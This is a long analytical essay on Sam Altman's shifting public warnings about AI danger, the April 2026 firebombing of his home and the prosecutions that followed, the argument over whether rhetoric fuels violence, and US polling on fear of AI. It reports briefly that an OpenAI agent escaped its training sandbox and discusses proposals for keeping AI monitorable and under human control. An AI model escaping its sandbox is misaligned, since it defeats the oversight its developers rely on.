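The same caution applies to *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published on 8 June and Altman signed with Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist. They wrote that "entirely automating everything is not the future we want", because it would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but they could still expect that future without wanting it. They also named an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and thought that AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research, alongside its staff, by March 2028. They foresaw a long-term role for people in "deciding what is worth doing", but did not explain how many people could earn a living that way.

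Altman has since become more optimistic about the present. He wrote that he was "pretty sure" AI had created more jobs than it had destroyed so far, adding, "This is not what I expected" (The Decoder, *OpenAI CEO Altman is now "pretty sure" AI is net job-creating*). But in October he was still saying that AI would upend jobs, though young workers who started businesses could benefit (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shares his ‘chronic disappointment’ in Gen Z*).

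### How sure one can be

The evidence strongly favours reading the post as having two speakers. The quotation marks and the statements from before April would probably be enough on their own. Only Altman could confirm it, but nothing he has said about work in his own voice amounts to the first speaker's prediction.

Altman's exact point is much less certain. The second speaker could be Altman himself, a colleague or nobody in particular. Altman may have been teasing outsiders who fear for their jobs, or people in his own industry who predict the end of work while working longer hours than ever. The CNBC interview makes the latter plausible, but it took place five weeks later and neither man mentioned the post.

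The post is no evidence about whether an economy could collapse because machines did all the work, which is a question for economic theory. The BlackRock transcript is a much better source for Altman's forecast. In it, he predicted a few painful years and then new kinds of work, and admitted that he did not know how to keep the balance between workers and owners in the meantime.

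## Altman's statements about AI danger from 2015 to 2026

Altman had been warning about AI for eleven years before he called fear of it justified. He described the danger as enormous throughout that time, but his main fear, the alarm in his statements and the response he wanted all changed, sometimes within a few months.

### 2015 to 2023: extinction

Altman's best-known warning dates from February 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator and OpenAI did not yet exist. On his personal blog, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to Platformer, he added that evolution would continue and that humans "may go away" once they were no longer the fittest species. In part two, published a few days later, he asked governments to regulate the technology. He suggested, among other things, that self-improving software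 should need human approval for each new step past a certain checkpoint.

Altman was just as blunt once he had a product to sell. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out, he said that if AI goes badly "it's lights-out for all of us". Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, set this remark beside Altman's equally strong hopes for AI.

In May 2023, Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, explained in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* why they were building the technology despite its dangers. They believed that AI would lead to a much better world and that trying to stop it would be both risky and very difficult. They proposed an international inspectorate for the most powerful systems, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and suggested that the leading developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities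 grew each year. They also wanted people around the world to set the bounds for AI democratically, but admitted, "We don't yet know how to design such a mechanism".

The same month, Altman signed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it too.

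### 2025: a gentler tone

By 2025 Altman often sounded calmer. At the TED conference that April, Chris Anderson imagined being a management consultant who had just seen what ChatGPT could draw and wondered about the future. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the future of AI safety*, Altman replied that people can either worry that the machine does everything they do or see a new tool that lets them do more. On safety, he defended iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each, and learning from mistakes while the stakes are fairly low.

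In June he published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity", which said that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far this was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He was still worried, despite the title. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any one person, company or country. He gave almost the same warning about concentrated power in April 2026.

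On a podcast that year, he also compared the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, whose scientists looked at their creation and asked, "what have we done?" He had proposed a Manhattan Project for AI ten years earlier, in his email to Musk.

In November 2025 OpenAI warned that superintelligent systems could pose catastrophic risks. Rediff's *OpenAI WARNS Of Superintelligence Risks* (2025) reported that the company recommended shared standards among frontier laboratories, public oversight, regular measurement of AI's effects and an "AI-resilient ecosystem". So when Altman called for a society-wide response in April 2026, it was already company policy.

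### April to September 2026: power and pace

The blog post of 10 April 2026 added less to Altman's account of the danger than the attention it received would suggest. It differed from his 2015 statements mainly in its audience. He was now addressing people who were already alarmed about AI, and he told them they had good reason to be but asked them to calm down. In 2015 he had been trying to alarm people who had barely thought about AI.

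In his statement of principles two weeks later, Altman gave examples of what the wider response might involve, such as defences that work against any new pathogen, and using AI to find and repair flaws in critical software before attackers find them. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and competitors to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He could also imagine trading "some empowerment for more resilience", a notable concession because his usual remedy is to give people more AI. He called OpenAI's early fear about publishing the trained parameters of its GPT-2 model "a misplaced worry".

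The measures Altman proposed became more restrictive over the summer. In June he and Pachocki backed an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. They expected that AI systems doing AI research would determine the pace of progress.

In August, however, Altman told the podcaster David Senra that the industry talked mainly about doom and job losses. His chief worry in that interview was that a few companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. SiliconANGLE quoted him as saying, "Society and the model will evolve together," which is again the idea behind iterative deployment. TechRadar's *The right approach is for people to deeply control the future* said he was believed to be referring to Amodei.

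Any quarrel between Altman and Dario Amodei did not stop them agreeing in September. When Amodei published an essay on slowing the most advanced AI development, Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Manton Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026) quotes the reply, in which Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The same month, Altman asked the United Nations Security Council for shared standards, named loss of control and concentrated power as the two ways AI could go very badly, and said at Dreamforce that the world was right to be afraid.

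### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November Altman and Brockman published their fullest argument for limits, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They start from the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment" and leave people in charge, which they treat as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes relative to people. They look at AI development through three "lenses": commercial, national and human. They argue that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power, and that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. Both are reasons to go faster. But people also have an interest in keeping control of their future, and they see this as a reason for a limit because competition between companies or countries doesn't protect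 that interest by itself.

The key step in the argument is that alignment would not be enough. "Even if we succeed in building perfectly aligned AI," they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." For example, a beginner at chess might get advice from a grandmaster who sincerely wants the beginner to win. The beginner can't judge the advice but soon learns that ignoring it loses games, and eventually is only moving the pieces. Something similar could happen to a government or a company advised by a superintelligence, even one with excellent intentions.

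Two principles follow:

- There should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. They can loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable.
- Before going past each successive threshold of capability, a developer should have to show that it has sufficient safeguards.

Applying either principle requires a way to measure capability. Altman and Brockman favour perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, used alongside other tests. If a model predicts each word of an *N*-word passage from the words before it, and gives the correct words probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ, its perplexity is the *N*th root of 1/(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ). A model that always gave the correct word a probability of one tenth would score 10, the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. One that always gave it a probability of one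 half would score 2, so lower scores are better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Pachocki had proposed the measure eight days earlier and acknowledged some of its problems. Scores are hard to compare between laboratories, and they miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step before it answers. OpenAI's published scores come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't check them. The proposed limit is also relative to people, but language models have been better than people at guessing the next word for years. Perplexity can rank models, but it doesn't show how far any of them exceeds human intelligence.

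Passing the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. This is a sensible place to start, because a developer needs to see what its system is doing to show that other safeguards work.

Altman and Brockman want these rules to be shared so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind reckless ones. In September an OpenAI agent broke out of its training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the company paused training and testing of its strongest models. They write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". They also write that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future to have it.

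The proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it or what would happen to one that didn't. They write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. But Faisal notes that they never mention government, whereas Amodei had published detailed proposals for legislation hours earlier. In 2023, Altman and Brockman wanted international inspectors.

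In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education writer Downes (2026) called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This is too harsh on the second principle, which would make developers prove that a system is safe enough before they go further. But if each developer judges its own proof, the limit will loosen whenever that developer feels confident, and Downes will be right that there are no limits.

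Landymore thought an AI company's chief executive worrying about AI's progress could be a story in *The Onion*: "If only there was someone who could do something about it." The essay does contain an answer, which is that one company stopping alone would mostly hand the lead to others. That answer is weaker for a company near the front than for one far behind, because a leader's pause takes some of the pressure off everyone else.

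That day, Amodei was more concerned with how fast AI advances, and Altman and Brockman with how much smarter than people it should be allowed to get (Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Landymore's headline about Altman worrying that AI is progressing "too fast" fits Amodei better. The two concerns overlap in practice, because if every threshold requires new safeguards, progress can go no faster than the work on safeguards. But a ceiling on AI's intelligence would also stop a laboratory that approached it slowly.

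### What stayed the same and what moved

Altman has consistently said that superhuman AI could be disastrous but could also make life enormously better. Since OpenAI's founding, he has also said that people who worry about such AI should be the ones to build it.

The danger Altman talks about most has moved from extinction towards power and control. In 2015 he said humans might "go away". In April 2026 he wrote about new threats, a hard economic transition and a few companies with too much power. By November he worried that people might survive perfectly well but no longer be in charge. His tone was stark in 2015 and early 2023, almost soothing in "The Gentle Singularity", and graver again during 2026.

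Altman's November 2026 essay looks more like a return to an old idea than a change of mind. Its thresholds resemble the checkpoints he proposed in 2015, and pacing the frontier is similar to the yearly cap on progress he floated in 2023. In between, he put more emphasis on wide access and on helping society adapt. The essay is less specific about government than his earlier proposals were.

So the April post reflects a period, over by September, when Altman stressed adaptation over restraint, rather than a change in his view about whether AI is dangerous.

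### Belief, advertising or circumstance

The simplest explanation is that Altman means what he says. He gave his starkest warning before he had an AI company, and he has repeated the main point to programmers, diplomats and customers. A sincere person's emphasis would change as he learned. Someone who feared extinction in 2015 might reasonably pay more attention to jobs and monopolies once real products and companies existed, then return to loss of control after an agent broke out of its sandbox. Building what he feared need not contradict his sincerity if he reasons as OpenAI's founders did about Google.

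Another explanation is that warnings about AI help companies sell it. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, argues that technology's "prophets" present godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can protect humanity from it. Warning that software might end civilisation also implies that it is capable enough for ordinary business work. Such warnings give investors a reason to pay for something far larger than a chatbot, and can make the builder seem indispensable. Fear helped OpenAI recruit in its early days, as Altman's pitch to researchers shows. When the company held back GPT-2 in 2019, critics accused it of seeking publicity.

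This argument is most convincing for dangers that are vast, vague and distant. It is less convincing for an admission that OpenAI's own agent escaped, which would make many customers nervous. It also doesn't easily explain Altman's statements in 2015, although he was then a few months from raising money for an AI laboratory. Dresser, at least, did not think that frightening people was good for business, since her April memo to staff expected OpenAI's positive message to beat Anthropic's story of fear.

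The third possibility is that Altman adjusts what he says to his audience and to events. The strongest evidence for this is his timing. He asked for calm on the day someone attacked his house, agreed to pace the frontier in reply to Amodei, and published the November essay within hours of Amodei's next one. Five days before that essay, Axios reported that executives at rival companies were criticising a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted earlier as thezvi, writes in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026) that this criticism often comes from OpenAI, and he considers it an uncharitable account of what Amodei believes. "People must remain in control" is a fine principle, but it is also a convenient slogan to use against a competitor accused of wanting the opposite.

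However, Free Press Journal's *People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future* (2026) had reported Altman making the same case almost four weeks before the essay, so the essay was not a hasty answer to Amodei. Altman may also have sincerely changed his mind. During the same few months, the sandbox escape gave him a better reason to talk about control and the rivalry with Anthropic gave him a more profitable one, so the timing can't show which reason motivated him.

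Altman's warnings probably have more than one explanation. The record best fits a lasting belief that AI is dangerous, though which danger he stresses depends a lot on the moment. Advertising is a weaker explanation for why he began to warn people, but it could help explain why he

 has continued, since he is an executive with so much to sell.

### Newton's objection to the call for calm

The best-known criticism of the April post came from Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Newton agreed with Altman's condemnation of violence, which he called terrifying, morally wrong and ineffective, but objected to the phrase "de-escalate the rhetoric". As evidence that AI executives had escalated the rhetoric themselves, he quoted Musk's "We are summoning the demon" from 2014 and Amodei's "Humanity needs to wake up" from January 2026 alongside Altman's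 own warnings. He argued that the public's dislike of AI was "co-created by the people building the systems", not invented by journalists. He found the call for calm unconvincing, especially while OpenAI was lobbying against regulation.

Newton thinks the executives, including Altman, were being honest rather than hyping AI, and he cites the ability of Anthropic's Mythos to find unknown flaws in decades-old software. This makes his objection harder to answer, because if the warnings were true, it is unclear why people should now tone down their language.

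One reply is Soares's point about high stakes and bad strategies, that a person can consistently warn of danger and condemn violence. This is a good defence of Altman's plea against "explosions", but he asked for less heated rhetoric as well as less violent tactics. The request about rhetoric was reasonable if he meant personal abuse, or talk that treats executives as targets. If he meant that people should describe the danger in milder terms, he was asking them to be more restrained than he had been.

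Altman's interest in the subject is a reason to give his warnings less weight, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small. A locksmith profits from fear of burglary, but that doesn't make burglary rare, and anyone can check the crime figures. If Altman would have issued a warning whether or not it was true, we learn nothing new from it and have to judge the danger from other evidence.

### What public statements cannot show

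Altman's public statements are weak evidence of his motives, because he could have written most of them whether he was sincere, selling something or acting tactically. The statements collected here also make him sound more alarmed than he probably was, because journalists repeat his 2015 line about extinction far more often than anything less dramatic he wrote that year.

We would learn more from private documents, especially any in which Altman estimated the danger for colleagues and had no audience to impress, and from decisions that were expensive for OpenAI. The September pause is the best candidate so far, but the claim that it was expensive comes from OpenAI, and the company had to deal with an escaped agent anyway. A better test would be a pause that no incident had forced, made when a competitor was about to overtake OpenAI.

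## Court records: the attack on Altman's home and the role of rhetoric

Altman called for calmer language and suggested that words had helped put him in danger. The attack of 10 April 2026 led to two prosecutions, and their records are the best evidence of what the accused man wanted and when he began to want it. As of July, those records contained allegations and pleas, and no judge or jury had decided whether he did what prosecutors allege, or why.

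### The federal case

The accused is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. The fullest account of the allegations is the affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, which FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) swore on 13 April to obtain an arrest warrant. It alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco and threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's property at about 3:37 a.m., setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly reached OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Cameras recorded both scenes, so the defence can probably dispute his intent more easily than his whereabouts.

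Police also found a document on him, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college the same day. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". He also listed the names and addresses of people who seem to be executives, board members and investors in AI companies. The second part concerns "our impending extinction". The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived, in which he wrote that Altman's survival would be "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself".

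Prosecutors brought two federal charges. Attempted destruction of property by means of explosives carries between five and 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm carries up to ten. The "firearm" in the second charge is an incendiary device, which federal registration law counts as a firearm.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) quotes the local US attorney, Craig Missakian, as saying that prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Neither charge requires proof of a political motive. The release also states that a complaint contains only allegations and that the defendant is presumed innocent.

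Moreno-Gama first appeared in federal court on a Friday between mid-April and early May. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported that the magistrate kept him in custody and set a preliminary hearing for 12 May. He still faced the federal charges in July.

### The state case and the defence

San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, is prosecuting Moreno-Gama separately under California law. Courthouse News counted eight state charges, including two of attempted murder and others of attempted arson. Attempted murder is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove, because prosecutors must show that he meant to kill someone. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson through his lawyer on 5 May, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

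In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", since the attack injured nobody. She also said that he is autistic and had been going through an acute mental health crisis. His parents said that his mental health problems had begun only recently and that he had never harmed anyone.

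Jenkins said there was no evidence of mental illness and described Moreno-Gama as "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". Her description doesn't really answer the defence, because people with severe delusions can still plan carefully. The document may help prosecutors prove intent, but the defence could use its reference to a divine sign as evidence of illness.

By July the defence was more specific. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that, after a hearing on 8 July, Ward said the defendant had been suffering from acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that qualifies him for diversion, which puts the prosecution on hold while a defendant gets treatment. Ward said the defence was not seeking diversion for the moment. The judge scheduled the preliminary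 hearing, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August.

Police have also considered whether he had help. In June, detectives were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, according to *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026), which summarises records obtained by the San Francisco Chronicle. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, and the federal complaint names no accomplice.

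### Did the New Yorker article play a part?

Robert Wright, writing in the NonZero Newsletter, interpreted Altman's word "incendiary" as suggesting that the New Yorker article had helped cause the attack. The Spokesman-Review reported that Altman expressed regret about his wording and took the word back after an editor at Transformer, a newsletter about AI, made the same complaint to him on X.

Moreno-Gama feared AI long before the article appeared. About two years before the attack, he joined the public Discord server (a chat forum) of PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in advanced AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that he wrote there on 3 December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Between January and March 2026, he published six long posts on the newsletter platform Substack. The Decoder (2026) gives the title of one as "A Eulogy for Man".

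He had also been thinking about violence for months. In January, reporters for the podcast *The Last Invention* noticed him on the Discord server of Stop AI, a separate protest group. He went by "Butlerian Jihad", after the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and had asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When the reporters asked what he meant, he said he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the head of a health insurer. The podcast's host then interviewed him, and Longview Investigations published the conversation after his arrest.

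In the interview, Moreno-Gama said his fear came from videos by people such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Their arguments made sense to him, and he worried that the other side mostly lacked good answers. Asked whether people should stop human extinction by any means necessary, he paused for a long time and said "no comment". Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because removing one person would not make much difference.

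The dates of his journey are probably the best evidence about the article's influence on him. The hotel records that Maxwell describes show that he checked in on 6 April, the day the New Yorker published it. Unless he read the 16,000-word article and left Texas within hours, he had decided to travel before it came out. This doesn't prove that he had already decided on an attack. He could also have read the article in San Francisco over the next four days, and it could have led him to focus on Altman instead of another executive.

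Nothing in the affidavit suggests that the suspect read the article. The article is about whether people can trust Altman, but the parts of the document that Villalobos describes concern extinction and the leaders of several companies. The affidavit doesn't mention any press article. That omission proves little by itself, because Villalobos included only the facts needed to justify an arrest. More about what the suspect had been reading could still come out in court.

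The evidence suggests that the article did not prompt the attack, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect. Altman's original suggestion was broader than a claim about one attacker, and it could be true even if Moreno-Gama never saw the article. Hostile coverage of a famous person may well lead more people to think about hurting him. But this attack is a poor example of that, because Moreno-Gama seems to have arrived in the city before he could have read the article.

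### The gunfire of 12 April

Two days later, someone in a passing car seemed to fire a gun towards Altman's home. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels*, wrote that the house had been "attacked twice in three days". Two attacks in a weekend would suggest the start of a campaign, so it matters whether the second incident was an attack.

The gunfire was probably not an attack on Altman's home. Police arrested two people and booked them for negligent discharge, which means firing a gun carelessly. In a statement to Fox News that thezvi quotes, an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had no connection to Altman and there was no sign of anyone targeting his home. OpenAI is not an independent investigator, but it had no obvious reason to play down a threat to its own chief executive. Without better evidence, the incident should not be counted as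 an attack inspired by fear of AI.

The San Francisco Standard, which first reported the gunfire as an apparent second attack, printed Altman's address and a picture of the house. thezvi called this the most irresponsible reaction. Unlike making an argument about extinction, publishing an address can help an attacker find the target, and it is much easier to avoid.

### Who should change their language

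Jenkins announced the state charges on 13 April and, in the same news conference, asked the country to reflect on "the often incendiary rhetoric" about AI. She did not say whose rhetoric she meant. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". Several people replied that AI executives had warned of disaster too, an objection Newton also made to Altman.

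PauseAI received much of the blame. Its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. PauseAI said that Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages in about two years and that none contained an explicit call to violence. Moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. PauseAI added that frightened people will look for something to do, and that without peaceful movements they would act alone, with nobody urging restraint.

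That argument is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case doesn't support it well. He had found two organised groups, and neither stopped him. Duffy reports in *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* that Stop AI told Moreno-Gama he would be banned for speaking about violence, and that the group says he then stopped posting. The rule sensibly kept such talk off the forum, but it may also have left him with fewer people to talk him out of violence. Agustín Covarrubias, of the AI safety nonprofit Kairos, thought it wrong to blame the safety community but said it should work to prevent radicalisation, since people can mistake an argument about very high stakes for permission to do anything.

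OpenAI staff disagreed in public about criticism of AI. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global policy, said that some of it was "not necessarily responsible" and that such ideas "do have consequences". Jason Wolfe, who works on alignment there, objected that it was bad for public debate to lump all critics together as doomers and to suggest that they shouldn't voice their concerns. Wolfe changed his view of Lehane's remarks after reading them in full, because Lehane had also said that people had legitimate reasons to ask questions.

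thezvi makes the most careful attempt to say which language is dangerous, separating claims about cause and effect from moral accusations against people. In his view, writers can say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, or give a probability of that, as long as they believe it. But he says people should stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and stop saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think these things are accurate. He criticised a few campaigners on his own side for using such language, and said that anyone who finds a violent person echoing their words should examine those words closely.

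This is a good rule because it excludes little that people need to hear. "This machine may kill everyone" tells people about a danger they might be able to prevent, and adding "its maker is a murderer" only gives them a reason to hate someone. The rule might not have stopped Moreno-Gama, though. By his own account, he was moved by a set of arguments and the weakness of the replies, and the rule allows claims about danger such as "our impending extinction." If that account is right, better answers to the arguments, or a convincing plan to deal with the danger, would have done more to stop him than milder language.

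Some people want to go further and stop campaigners from talking about extinction at all. One commentator wrote that those "promoting the idea of AI ending humanity" were contributing to the violence and had to stop. An X user whom thezvi quotes pointed out that this assumes either that no new technology could ever threaten humanity's existence, or that one could but nobody would be allowed to mention it. Neither position is sensible. A rule against frightening claims would also silence the true ones, and would do the most harm when the danger was real.

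A rule against describing a danger truthfully because a listener might turn violent would also be hard to apply fairly. Altman's own 2015 warning would break it as clearly as anything Moreno-Gama heard from Yudkowsky. If campaigners may describe a danger truthfully despite that risk, then journalists, including the New Yorker's reporters, may also describe an executive's conduct truthfully.

### What one attack can show about cause

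Political violence in America was a growing worry before the attack on Altman's home. Robert Pape, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that a growing number of Americans accept violence against officials or companies when it serves a cause they believe in. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported both findings, but neither isolates the effect of rhetoric. Pape's is about attitudes, and far more people excuse violence than commit it. The Princeton count doesn't show what the people responsible had been reading or hearing. Threats have risen against politicians of both parties, so thezvi argues that much of the explanation must lie outside AI.

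The applause for the attack supports the same conclusion. Duffy found one X user who compared the attacker to Mangione and called both men heroes, and several others who called the attack "justified". thezvi was most alarmed by approving Instagram comments from ordinary people who seemed to have no interest in extinction. Some of this approval probably came from anger at rich executives, which would exist even if nobody had heard of superintelligence.

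A single attack is very weak evidence about whether rhetoric makes attacks more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people are badly frightened of AI and that each has a one in ten million chance of attacking someone over it in a given year. The average would be one attack a year. If harsher rhetoric doubled everyone's chance, the average would be two. Assuming attacks happen independently, the probability of exactly one attack in a year is about 37 per cent with the milder rhetoric and 27 per cent with the harsher. These probabilities are so close that seeing one attack barely helps to tell the two cases apart.

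Knowing what Moreno-Gama read doesn't show whether it led him to attack. Campaigners may have frightened him, or he may have sought them out because he was already frightened, and thezvi notes that nobody knows how much of each was true. He may also have been mentally ill, in which case his beliefs could have become the focus of the illness without causing it. Thousands of people have watched the same videos and harmed no one. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare many attackers with equally frightened people who had heard the same things but never attacked anyone.

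People also disagree about how violence affects a cause. thezvi thinks nothing hurts it more. Doug McAdam, a Stanford sociologist who studies social movements, told Duffy that movements often produce a "radical flank", and that its outbursts have sometimes made the moderates look more credible. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, feared instead that such attacks would make an overwhelmingly peaceful movement look dangerous. Both could happen at once, since a company may become more willing to talk to moderates while the public becomes less willing to join them.

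## Surveys: who fears AI and what they fear

Very few people who fear AI ever attack anyone, and polls are the best way to count the rest. By the time Altman called their fear justified, about half of American adults had been saying for almost three years that AI made them more concerned than excited. Surveys can show how many people are afraid and of what, but not that the fear is warranted, because most respondents have no special knowledge of where AI is heading and the danger doesn't depend on how many people notice it.

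### How many people are worried

AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults between 24 and 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the first figure was probably between 61 and 67 per cent among all American adults.

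The Pew Research Center had found almost the same in February, before the attack on Altman's home. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of 5,119 adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace about right, 2 per cent thought it too slow, and 16 per cent chose "not sure". AP-NORC's answers leave room for almost no undecided people, yet its "too quickly" figure is only a point higher. The polls were seven months apart, but the comparison suggests that unsure people mostly say the pace is fine when they have to choose, and that those who think AI is moving too fast hold that view fairly firmly.

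Other results depend much more on the question. In the same February survey, Pew asked whether AI's effect on society over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both, and 16 per cent chose positive and 40 per cent negative. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42 per cent of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39 per cent more harmful. The share of pessimists is about the same in both polls, but the share of optimists is more than twice as large in the second, probably mainly because 44 per cent of Pew's sample said "equally" or "not sure", while the foundation's figures leave only 19 per cent for every other answer. The foundation also polled voters, who differ somewhat from adults in general. A journalist could reach opposite conclusions about whether more Americans expect help or harm, depending on which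 poll they used.

### The trend, and whether April 2026 changed it

The safest way to follow a trend is to use one pollster's answers to one question. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* gives these percentages for "more concerned than excited":

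| Survey | All adults | Ages 18 to 29 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | 37 | 31 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 29 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 42 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 39 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 47 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 55 |

According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn tasks people usually do, so that year's figure is slightly less comparable. Nearly all of the overall rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, during ChatGPT's first months. Since then the overall figure has barely changed, but young adults have become much more worried.

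Answers to this question show no clear effect from the events of April 2026. The two-point rise between June 2025 and June 2026 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 3,488.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has better evidence, because it surveyed mostly the same people shortly before and after April. In February and March, 42 per cent of about 1,300 adults expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative. In June and July, 40 per cent did, and the difference is well within the margin of error. The surveys can't rule out a scare that lasted only a few weeks, because it would have faded before the second survey.

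Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise a lot, from 49 to 61 per cent. Someone had fired shots at a councillor's home over a data centre that April, which could explain the rise, but so could local campaigns and electricity prices, and the survey can't separate their effects.

Combining different polls would be misleading. Fox News found in January that 59 per cent said AI was moving "too quickly", as reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Pew found 63 per cent in February. An Economist/YouGov poll found 71 per cent in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September. Differences between the pollsters could account for both the apparent jump after the attack and the later fall.

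Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a yearly survey with Bentley University, reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 per cent in 2025 to 39 per cent in 2026. The share had been 40 per cent in 2023, so the 2026 figure is close to the earlier level. Because the survey is yearly, nobody can tie the change to a particular month.

### Who is worried

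Young adults use AI a great deal, but they have become some of the people in the country most wary of it. In Pew's February survey, 48 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for society, against 37 per cent of those aged 50 or over. Gallup found that 47 per cent of under-30s thought AI did more harm than good, up from 27 per cent two years earlier. Age matters less when pollsters ask only whether people are concerned. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), 81 per cent of millennials and 82 per cent of baby boomers were at least somewhat concerned.

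People who use AI often are less worried about it than people who don't. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54 per cent of non-users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 29 per cent of heavy users. Young people could still be more pessimistic overall if heavy users worry less than non-users of the same age, but young people worry more than older people who use AI equally often. People who dislike AI also tend to avoid it, so the difference between users and non-users doesn't show that using AI reduces fear.

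Women are more worried than men. In Pew figures reported by The Washington Stand, 68 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men thought AI was moving too fast.

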